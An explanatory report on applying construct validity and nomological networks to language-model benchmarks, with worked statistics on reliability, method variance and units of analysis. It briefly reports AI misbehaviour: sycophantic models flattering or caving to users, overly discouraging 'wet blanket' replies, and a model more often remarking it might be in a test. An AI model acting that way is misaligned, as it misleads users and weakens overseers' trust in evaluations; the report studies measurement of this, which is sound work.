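# Nomological networks for measures of sycophancy, honesty, harmfulness and bias in language models

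## Constructs, measures and the 1955 proposal of Cronbach and Meehl

A nomological network is a written set of predictions about how a test score should behave if the test measures what its makers intend. The predictions cover which other scores should rise and fall with it, which should not, and what should change it. "Nomological" comes from the Greek word for "law". The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which dealt with traits such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Developers and researchers face the same problem with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They publish scores for a model's sycophancy, honesty, harmfulness and bias, but they can't measure any of these directly, as they can a model's size.

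### A halved score

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship questions. To compare models, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each as if that model had written the earlier replies, and let it continue. A Claude model used as an automatic grader then judged whether the new model pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and was frank.

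The new model is probably less sycophantic than Opus 4.6, but the drop in measured sycophancy is not enough to show this. The grader must have applied the same standard to both models, and the drop must be larger than the difference expected by chance between two runs of the same test. The test conversations came from the failures of earlier models. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, an equally sycophantic successor that failed in other conversations would appear less sycophantic on this test. The new model must also behave the same way outside a test. Finally, it must not have become merely disagreeable, since a model that contradicts everybody would do very well on a test where every user should be contradicted.

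Those last two worries have some basis. In its June 2026 assessment of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found it markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralizing. Remarks that it might be in a test were also significantly more common in its output than in that of earlier models, though Anthropic saw only modest effects of this on behaviour.

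Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a toxicity score need not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. A sycophancy rate is based on a count, so halving it does mean half as many flagged replies on the same set of conversations, but it does not necessarily mean that the underlying tendency has halved.

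Anthropic also reports that after it trained the new model on invented relationship scenarios, sycophancy fell across the other kinds of advice as well, as one would expect if the training had changed something general. Anthropic does not attribute this drop to the training data, because much else changed between the two models and it had no comparison model trained without that data.

### The vocabulary of measurement

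A construct is an attribute that researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. A measure, or metric, is a procedure that yields a score meant to reflect the construct. A measure for a language model consists of a set of prompts, a rule for scoring the replies and a way of averaging the scores. A benchmark is a standardised measure that others can run on many models. An LLM judge, a second language model given grading instructions, often scores free-text replies.

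This report uses working definitions of the four constructs. Sycophancy is the tendency to fit answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, in ways that make the answers less accurate or the advice less sound. Honesty is the match between what a model asserts and what it internally represents as true, so an honest model can still be wrong. Harmfulness is the tendency to produce output that injures people or helps someone injure them. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays social groups, when the task does not justify that difference.

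People disagree about what each of these sentences means. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) used the word to cover validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattery. A test of whether a model abandons a correct sum when the user objects would miss most of these behaviours.

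Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If a second run of the same test puts the same models in a very different order, reliability is low. Averaging over many replies usually raises reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares LLM judges with human raters. On single replies, the correlations between them ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and averaging the scores for each model improved agreement substantially.

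But averaging removes only random error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges mark student essays repeatedly. One or two markings by the same judge were enough for a stable score, and further markings made it no more accurate. Judges whose marks tracked human marks about equally well differed in severity by as much as 219 points on a 1000-point scale. All five changes of judge version in the study shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. If a developer upgraded the judge between two sycophancy tests, the measured sycophancy could fall because of the upgrade alone.

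Many predictions in a nomological network concern correlations. Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks, so it reflects only how well the two orderings agree. Squaring r gives the share of variance that a straight-line relation accounts for, which is 9% at r = 0.3 and 64% at r = 0.8. If scores on two tests follow a joint bell curve and two models are picked at random, the model that scores higher on the first test also scores higher on the second about 60% of the time at r = 0.3 and about 80% at r = 0.8, compared with 50% by chance.

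Researchers have found both weak and strong correlations when checking LLM judges against people. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.30 between the judge's scores and the consensus of three human raters, with 0.58 for an image task and less than 0.2 for each of two writing tasks. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between judge and human scores for the fluency of the same 100 outputs. The Pearson correlation can be higher when a few very bad outputs score far below the rest and raise it, even though the judge and the humans agree less on how to rank the others.

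Other predictions concern how training should change a score, so the stages of training matter. Developers typically use three, according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from prompts paired with suitable responses. Preference training then uses comparisons showing which answers people or other models prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate reward model that learns to predict these preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, trains directly on the pairs of answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether a sum is right. The order varies. Among the open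 models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through DPO before its reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5 8B went through DPO after it.

### Tests with no accepted criterion

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two methods were already familiar. An employer who gives applicants a block-handling test can correlate their scores with a criterion, such as later performance on the job. The maker of an arithmetic exam can define the universe of problems that pupils should be able to solve and sample from it. Neither method worked for a test of anxiety, because psychologists had no outcome they would all accept as anxiety itself and no agreed list of tasks to sample from. The committee used the term "construct validity" for the kind of validity such a test needs, and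 Cronbach and Meehl wrote for this situation.

An expert's judgement is itself a fallible measure, so it should not automatically serve as the criterion for validating a test. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test scores rigidity by whether patients count the dots in a figure. Both are small samples of the behaviour that the word "rigidity" covers, and there is no obvious reason to treat straightening a blotter as better evidence than counting dots. The same applies to human ratings of sycophancy and to the verdicts of an LLM judge.

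Cronbach and Meehl's own answer drew on the philosophy of science of the day. They wrote that making clear what something is means to "set forth the laws in which it occurs". These laws may be statistical, and they may relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to each other. The interlocking system of laws is the nomological network. It defines its constructs implicitly, so anxiety is whatever has the relations that the laws about anxiety describe. Cronbach and Meehl required that some of the laws involve observables and that the steps from the network to a prediction be explicit and public.

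A small network for sycophancy might contain two laws: training on the preferences of raters who like agreement increases sycophancy, and sycophancy makes a model more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objects. Together they imply that more of this training makes a model more likely to drop correct answers when users object. This prediction contains only observable terms, so researchers can test it by counting dropped answers.

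Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example in which a test called X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible. For example, X might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give a different result from a threat to their grades.

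Cronbach and Meehl therefore add links. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average scores follow a sensible order, from patients with anxiety states, through patients with reactive depression and people without a diagnosis, to those with psychopathic personality. Sweating over psychology correlates 0.60 with sweating over mathematics, so the reaction isn't peculiar to one subject. X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aims and values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for X rests on the whole pattern, since no single figure is impressive, and the negligible correlations matter as much to it as the strong ones.

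A better measure can also replace the observations that first gave a construct its meaning. The concept of temperature began with the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. The height of a mercury column agreed roughly with that feeling, different observers read it alike, and it was related more regularly than touch to melting points and the pressure of gases. Kinetic theory later explained why. People now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. If sycophancy research went the same way, it would start with human ratings, and researchers could eventually trust a measure with better links to other variables over those ratings.

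A score can reflect a construct to a greater or lesser degree, and Cronbach and Meehl showed in 1955 how to put rough limits on that degree. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl doubted that any single coefficient could sum up construct validity.

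Cronbach and Meehl valued experiments as well as correlations. Scores on a good intelligence test should rise when coaching improves a pupil's thinking at school, but not when it improves only test-taking. A personality test has another weakness if scores change when people are told to "make yourself look good to an employer". Both cases bear on the Claude result, in which the model was trained on invented conversations and then scored better on a test it might recognize.

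Researchers also have to write the network down, because people use the same word for different things. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test is invalid and the second that it is valid. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's laws were crude and only partly explicit, which left the meaning of its constructs vague. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the vaguer the network, the harder it is to tell which.

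### How often benchmark makers do this

Researchers who test language models have "largely ignored" these standards, according to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026). *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and finds that they have no shared measurement language. In a sign of change, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two of psychology's standard checks to 56 benchmarks, testing whether measures of the same construct agree and whether measures of different constructs diverge.

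The most careful count is in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded how each article defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

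Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. About half of those definitions were contested (47.8% in the text, slightly over half by the counts in the appendix). Alignment benchmarks often measured concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% of the articles reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so for most of the rest a reader cannot tell a real difference between models from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

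The closest thing in the review to a test of a nomological network is a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which 35.2% of the articles made. Most of those articles also offered a reason for the agreement or disagreement they found. These explanations are useful, but explaining a correlation afterwards is much easier than predicting it, and Cronbach and Meehl warned against treating such an explanation as a substitute for a prediction. The reviewers asked only about similar phenomena, so the review does not count the articles that checked for a weak correlation where theory predicts one.

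These percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles that two reviewers coded, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as Anthropic's relationship test.

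## How to write down a nomological network and score it against data

### From a word to a testable link

Researchers have to decide what they want to measure before they can write down a prediction. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes the background concept, which is everything people associate with a word, from the systematized concept, which is the definition a particular study adopts. This distinction separates disputes about meaning from disputes about measurement. For example, someone who objects that an index of democracy ignores economic equality is disputing the definition. But if the definition requires universal suffrage and the index counts only men's right to vote, the fault is in the measure.

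Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to generative AI, using text that demeans social groups as their running example. A researcher first picks the groups, then searches social psychology and linguistics for patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. A reply's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. The researcher makes these choices before anybody trains a classifier or writes instructions for annotators, so people who know nothing about machine learning can object to them. Disabled people might point out, for instance, that the list omits calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues write that AI researchers often appear to skip this stage and go straight from a broad idea to a benchmark.

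For sycophancy, the background concept ranges from flattery to caving in under pressure. A definition narrow enough to test might be the increase in the probability that a model asserts a false claim when the user professes to believe it. To measure this, a researcher asks every question with and without the user's stated belief, then subtracts the rate of false assertions without it from the rate with it. The subtraction removes cases where the model gives the wrong answer both times, which show ignorance rather than sycophancy. Flattery falls outside this definition, so it becomes a neighbouring construct with its own test.

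The next step is to list the other neighbours, both those that should rise and fall with sycophancy and those that could produce the same score without it. A model with more general capability, the broad ability that raises scores on many unrelated tests, may be better at working out what the user wants to hear. A model that follows instructions very closely may treat the user's opinion as an instruction. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that defining a construct always implies distinctions from other constructs, and that test makers should check those distinctions before they publish.

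Each link then needs a sign, a size and the conditions under which it should hold. For example, one prediction might be that across 100 chat models, with one average score per model and all questions in English, the correlation between sycophancy and general capability lies between −0.30 and 0.30. The unit of analysis here is the model. Two scores could be unrelated across models but strongly related across prompts, so a prediction that doesn't name its unit is hard to disprove.

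Predicting a range for a correlation is often better than predicting only a minimum. Wallach and colleagues compare demeaning text with hostile text. Much demeaning text is also hostile, so a correlation near zero between measures of the two would be suspicious. A correlation near 1 would also be suspicious, because the measure of demeaning text might then be picking up only hostility.

The definitions also affect how much a researcher can learn when two tests unexpectedly disagree. If both tests use the same definition of sycophancy, the cause is probably the prompts, the scoring or the averaging. If one test covers flattery and the other covers only cases where the model drops its answer, the cause may be the definitions, the procedures or both. A network should therefore include at least one pair of tests that share a definition.

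The last thing to write down is which results would count as failure. If the network predicts a correlation of 0.50 between sycophancy and flattery and the study finds 0.20, some readers could count that as support because the sign is right, and others could count it as a failed prediction. A cut-off written down in advance decides which it is, although choosing the cut-off is partly a judgement.

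### Two constructs, two methods

A network's predictions can still be confirmed for the wrong reason. Campbell and Fiske imagine a theory that predicts a high correlation between traits A and B and none between A and C. An experimenter measures A and B by questionnaire and C by watching people's behaviour. The predicted pattern appears, but it might have appeared for any three traits measured this way, because the two questionnaires share a method that wasn't used for C. The same could easily happen with language models if one LLM judge scores both sycophancy and flattery, while capability is measured by multiple-choice accuracy. If the judge is generally harsh or lenient towards a model's style, that alone could produce the whole pattern.

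Method variance is the differences in scores that come from the testing procedure and not from the construct. Campbell and Fiske expose it by measuring several constructs ("traits") with each of several methods and putting all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The smallest such matrix has two constructs and two methods. The example below uses invented figures and a theory in which sycophancy and verbosity are unrelated. Reliabilities are in brackets.

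| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Sycophancy, judged replies | Verbosity, questionnaire | Verbosity, judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Sycophancy, judged replies | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Verbosity, questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Verbosity, judged replies | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

The correlations between two methods of measuring the same construct are 0.45 for sycophancy and 0.30 for verbosity. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They must also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method (0.10 and 0.15), and should exceed those between different constructs measured by the same method (0.35 and 0.25). Sycophancy meets all these criteria, but verbosity fails the last because the verbosity questionnaire correlates more strongly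 with the sycophancy questionnaire (0.35) than with judged verbosity (0.30).

Campbell and Fiske add that the constructs should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. Testing this requires at least three constructs, because two constructs give only one correlation per method, which is too few to form a pattern.

In real matrices collected from psychology, scores usually depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another. Each rating correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. A researcher who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. More likely, children who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything.

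Whether a response tendency counts as method variance depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, some respondents agree with almost any statement. This tendency is a source of error in a verbosity questionnaire, but it may be close to what a sycophancy test is meant to measure, so statistically removing it as method variance could also remove much of the construct.

Campbell and Fiske compared raw correlations by eye. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep their rules but first estimate each construct from several indicators, which corrects for random error, and then formally test whether one group of correlations exceeds another. They demonstrated this on 18,047 cases from an international school survey. Studies of language models rarely compare more than a few dozen, far too few for this method, so the simpler comparison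 is still useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies it to rankings of models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the same two kinds of evidence to judge whether a set of benchmarks reflects a common capability.

### Self-reports, judges and people

A study of 25 models from 17 developers illustrates method variance. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The 240 agree-or-disagree items yielded five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models. Three LLM judges rated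 the replies on the five scales, with no judge rating models from its own developer, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

The questionnaire's internal consistency was at least 0.93 on every scale, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least 0.965 with scores from the last 15. But self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour, compared with 0.51 between human ratings and LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored far below the average model on guardedness in its self-reports, while people rated it slightly above average. The questionnaire's results also depended heavily on the format of the items. When Contreras compared the agree-or-disagree items with multiple-choice scenarios written for the same traits, the average correlation between the two rankings of models was −0.07.

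For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, although the judges and the people agreed fairly well with each other (0.59). Self-reports and LLM judges may therefore have something in common that human raters lack.

To check whether a single shared construct could explain those three figures, we can suppose that the self-reports, the judges and the people reflect it with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 1. The correlation between self-reports and people is then *ac*. The other two correlations are *ab* and *bc*, and their product, *ab²c*, can't exceed *ac*. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but the observed value is only 0.18.

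With 25 models, though, the shortfall could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −0.36 to +0.07. In a separate test, self-reports tracked the judges more closely than they tracked people (p = 0.04), but this result would not be significant after correcting for testing five scales. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive but not established. An earlier version of the analysis appeared to rule out a single shared construct, until Contreras corrected an error in how the items were scored.

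Holding constant the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies raised the link between self-reports and judges' ratings from 0.53 to 0.67, so these surface features don't seem to explain it. Contreras suggests that training may have given models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. This is plausible but untested. If it's right, adding more LLM judges would not help, because they would share the same idea.

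The evidence of method variance is clearer for verbosity. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, while people's ratings correlated only 0.44. A developer that shortened its model's answers would get much better ratings from the judges, but users might not notice much improvement.

### What unreliable scores do to a correlation

A weak correlation can also come from noise. Random error makes scores more spread out, but it does not make two sets of scores vary together, so it shrinks the correlation between them. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then:

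observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose sycophancy and flattery truly correlate 0.50, and their tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The square root of 0.6 × 0.7 is about 0.65, so the expected correlation between the tests is 0.50 × 0.65, or about 0.32. Even if the two constructs were identical, the tests would correlate only about 0.65. Someone who wrote "0.50" into the network without allowing for the tests' unreliability would count a correct theory as a failure.

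Small samples add further uncertainty. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.64. You would need a little over 70 independent models for an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of that size from zero.

The formula can also be used in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This correction shows that noise can't explain most of the weak results in the 25-model study. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings, averaged for each model, at between 0.31 and 0.62, so the highest correlation the self-reports could have reached was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale. For guardedness, the correction only changes −0.14 to −0.18. For verbosity, it changes 0.40 to 0.71, but the interval around the original 0.40 includes zero, and the correction can't remove that uncertainty.

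The reliability estimate used to correct a correlation should be for the same unit of analysis as the correlation. In this study, agreement between people on single replies was only 0.18 to 0.43, but the correlations were between model averages, so using the single-reply figures would have overcorrected them.

The assumption of independent errors fails when two tests share a method. If the same judge scores both and misreads the same replies, its mistakes raise the correlation, and dividing by the square root raises it further. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when the people tested are unusually alike on a trait. A study restricted to recent models that all score low on sycophancy could therefore find weak correlations even if both tests were excellent.

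### One number for the whole pattern

*Quantifying Construct Validity* (Westen and Rosenthal, 2003) proposed two coefficients that summarize how well a set of predicted correlations matches the observed ones, though Cronbach and Meehl had doubts about such a summary. The simpler coefficient, *r*-alerting, is the correlation between the predicted and observed correlations. Westen and Rosenthal first apply Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], to each observed *r* to make the values closer to normally distributed. The transformation hardly changes small correlations and stretches large ones.

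*r*-alerting does not depend on the overall size of the observed correlations. In one demonstration, Westen and Rosenthal divided all the transformed values by ten, which left almost nothing to interpret, and *r*-alerting stayed at 0.96. Their second coefficient, *r*-contrast, also depends on the size of the observed correlations and on how strongly the comparison measures correlate with each other. It fell from 0.80 to 0.10 in the same demonstration.

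Neither one measures how far the predictions were from the results. For example, Westen and Rosenthal had 266 clinicians each describe an adolescent patient, and predicted how a new measure of histrionic personality would correlate with ten existing diagnoses. For three of the diagnoses (avoidant, schizoid and schizotypal) they predicted −0.50. When they measured the diagnoses by counting symptoms, the observed values were −0.07, −0.13 and −0.04. The three predictions were far too negative, but *r*-alerting was still 0.96 because these diagnoses had some of the lowest observed correlations of the ten.

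An invented network for a new sycophancy test makes the problem plainer. The predictions below already allow for unreliable scores.

| Other measure | Predicted *r* | Counts as failure | Observed *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sycophancy test | 0.70 | below 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | below 0.10 | 0.20 |
| General capability | 0.00 | below −0.30 or above 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Correcting users | −0.30 | above 0.00 | −0.10 |

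After Fisher's transformation, the observed values are 0.69, 0.20, 0.55 and −0.10, and their correlation with the predicted values is about 0.64. The most precise prediction, that sycophancy has no relation to capability, failed outright, though many readers would take the overall correlation as decent support for the test. That prediction also mattered most for ruling out a rival explanation. A zero correlation with capability would have been more informative than a positive correlation between two tests of how models respond to users, since almost any two such tests might correlate positively.

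The coefficient would have been about 0.90 if the correlation with capability had been exactly 0.00, so the failure on that link lowers it to 0.64. But a reader who sees only 0.64 can't tell a serious failure on one link from moderate misses on several. The coefficient is also very unstable with only four links. Of the 24 ways to assign the four observed correlations to the four measures, five match the predictions at least this well.

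More data would not solve this problem. If the study covered 100 models and the four comparison measures had a median correlation of 0.20 with each other, *r*-contrast would be about 0.40, with a p-value below 0.0001. That would rule out chance as the source of the overall match, but the capability prediction would be just as wrong.

The failed link also weakens the evidence for one that appeared to succeed. If the second sycophancy test also correlates 0.50 with capability, holding capability constant reduces the correlation between the two sycophancy tests from 0.60 to about 0.47. Some of their agreement would then be unrelated to sycophancy.

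Even a bad measure can get a high coefficient. Westen and Rosenthal point out that a researcher could predict a correlation of only 0.20 with another method of measuring the same trait, and 0.60 with an unrelated trait measured by the same method. If both predictions came true, the coefficient would be high, although the correlations would show that the measure's scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

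A summary coefficient is a reasonable way to compare two versions of a test on the same set of predictions, but it can't replace stating what would count as failure for each link. Checking those conditions also takes enough data. With 25 models, the observed correlation of 0.50 with capability has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, so the true value could still lie within the permitted range. With 100 independent models, the interval is about 0.34 to 0.63, which is outside the permitted range. The prediction has then failed, although the correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the test or the theory is wrong.

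## Models, prompts and items: the same correlation over different units

The claim "sycophancy correlates with confidence" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the data points are. They could be models, each with an average score for sycophancy and another for confidence. They could also be checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different stages of training), questions put to a single finished model, or conversations that people have rated. The correlation can be positive across one of these and negative across another, and both results can be correct.

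### Three models with opposite correlations

In this invented example, three models each answer three batches of questions. Each cell gives the model's average confidence in its answers, then its caving rate, which is the percentage of correct answers it drops when a user objects.

| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 30 | 60, 20 | 70, 10 | 60, 20 |
| B | 60, 45 | 70, 35 | 80, 25 | 70, 35 |
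| C | 70, 60 | 80, 50 | 90, 40 | 80, 50 |

Within each model, ten more points of confidence go with ten fewer points of caving, so the correlation is −1. Across the three model averages, ten more points of confidence go with 15 more points of caving, so the correlation is +1. If we ignore which model each pair came from, the correlation across all nine pairs is about 0.20.

The pooled figure is a mixture of the other two. Half of the variance in confidence and about 69% of the variance in caving lie between the models, which gives:

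pooled *r* = √(0.50 × 0.69) × (+1) + √(0.50 × 0.31) × (−1) ≈ 0.59 − 0.39 = 0.20

The weights depend on which models the researcher included. Adding models further out along the same upward trend would raise the pooled correlation, even if no model's behavior changed.

Two compatible theories could explain the example. One concerns behavior within a single model, which may give up an answer more readily when it is unsure of it. The other concerns differences between models. Raters may like answers that are both confident and agreeable, so models with more preference training become more confident and more sycophantic. The pooled correlation of 0.20 does not test either theory.

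Reversals like this also occur in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined whether models transfer a skill better between two African languages when they represent those languages in similar ways. When the task was picking out names in text, the correlation was −0.18 across all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 within each of the three models. One model, AfriBERTa, had the highest average similarity score and the lowest average performance, which pulled the pooled correlation below zero.

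### Groups and individuals

The formula above rearranges one from W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Sociologists at the time often had figures only for areas, and used them to draw conclusions about individuals. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show how wrong such conclusions could be. Across individuals, being Black and being illiterate correlated at 0.20. The percentages of Black and illiterate residents correlated at 0.77 across the 48 states and 0.95 across nine regions. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changed sign, from 0.12 across individuals to −0.53 across states and −0.62 across regions. Immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born people, but tended to live in regions with little illiteracy.

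Researchers now call this mistake the ecological fallacy. With language models, each model corresponds to a region and its replies to the residents. Averaging thousands of replies into one score per model often increases correlations, as merging states into regions did for Robinson, so a strong correlation between averages may be weak evidence about any single reply.

A company choosing between models wants to know how they differ, so a correlation across models uses the right unit. The fallacy is using that correlation to explain what happens within a model.

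Psychologists face the same problem with people. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, imagine that coffee makes every person more neurotic, yet people who drink a lot of it are less neurotic than people who drink little. They argue that differences between people can support a hypothesis about a process within people only if that process alone produces the differences. This condition is very hard to meet with language models, because developers use different data, raters and training methods, and any of these could make one model give in to users more than another.

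Molenaar and Campbell make a similar argument from the ergodic theorems in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009). Roughly, results about a population apply to an individual only if every individual follows the same process and the statistical properties of that process stay constant over time. A released model with fixed weights may well have constant statistical properties from one new conversation to the next, but a model in training does not. There is little reason to assume that models from different developers follow the same process.

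The limited data on people suggest that the problem is common. In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), Fisher and colleagues compared correlations within and between people and found up to four times as much variance in individuals as in groups. According to the summary in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but some individuals showed no correlation over time, and a few were apparently more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

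Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that a trait inferred from differences between people can cause differences in their test scores without causing anything in any one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that such a trait must act within people if it is a cause at all. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), crediting Weinberger with making clear how strong the assumptions are behind models that infer such traits. On either view, a correlation across language models is not enough to show that sycophancy makes a particular model give in.

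### What each unit can support

In the table below, X stands for any other variable, such as confidence.

| Data points | What a correlation can support | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Models, one average each | Models with more X tend to be more sycophantic | Raising X in a model would make it more sycophantic |
| Checkpoints of one model | X and sycophancy changed together in this training run | One caused the other, or another run would go the same way |
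| Questions put to one model | This model caves more on questions with more X | Models with more X cave more |
| Conversations rated by people | The sycophancy score agrees with what people notice | Both reflect sycophancy and not, say, tone or length |

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) defines its unit as one question combined with one version of the user's suggestion and one suggested answer. A model's "firmness" is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested answer, measured before the user suggests anything. A "flip" occurs when the model switches to the suggested answer. On the theory that models hold on to answers they are sure of, flips within one model should become rarer as firmness rises. A model that drops its correct answer for a third option has caved without flipping, so the definition of caving still matters.

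A finding that holds within every model is better evidence for such a theory than a single pooled correlation. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) covers 17,276 conversations with eight models. All eight almost always kept to well-established facts under pressure, but on matched puzzles each adopted the user's answer more often when that answer took more work to refute. Differences between the models can't produce this pattern, because each comparison is within one model.

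The 17,276 conversations are not independent, however, because they draw on only 62 established facts and on policy questions from five topics. The study's intervals account for this because they come from resampling questions or topics rather than individual conversations.

### Few models, and related ones

A correlation across models usually rests on few data points. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.66. Fisher's transformation turns 0.30 into 0.31, the margin on that scale is 1.96/√(20 − 3), or about 0.48, and transforming the two ends back gives the interval. Asking each model 10,000 questions instead of 100 would make its average more precise but wouldn't increase the number of models.

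The interval also assumes that the 20 models are independent. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, and many open models start from the same base model. As an extreme example, if the 20 models formed five families of four with identical scores within each family, there would be only five independent data points, and the interval would run from −0.79 to 0.93.

The developer's name is only a rough guide to which models are related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures relatedness from the models' answers. It takes the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. It then compares this rate with a baseline estimated from the other models, because almost every model gives the same wrong answer to some questions.

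A clustered bootstrap is one way to allow for related models. An ordinary bootstrap draws models at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. A clustered bootstrap draws developers instead and includes all the models from each one drawn. If the correlation depends on one developer's models, it will change a lot whenever the draw leaves them out, and the interval will be wide.

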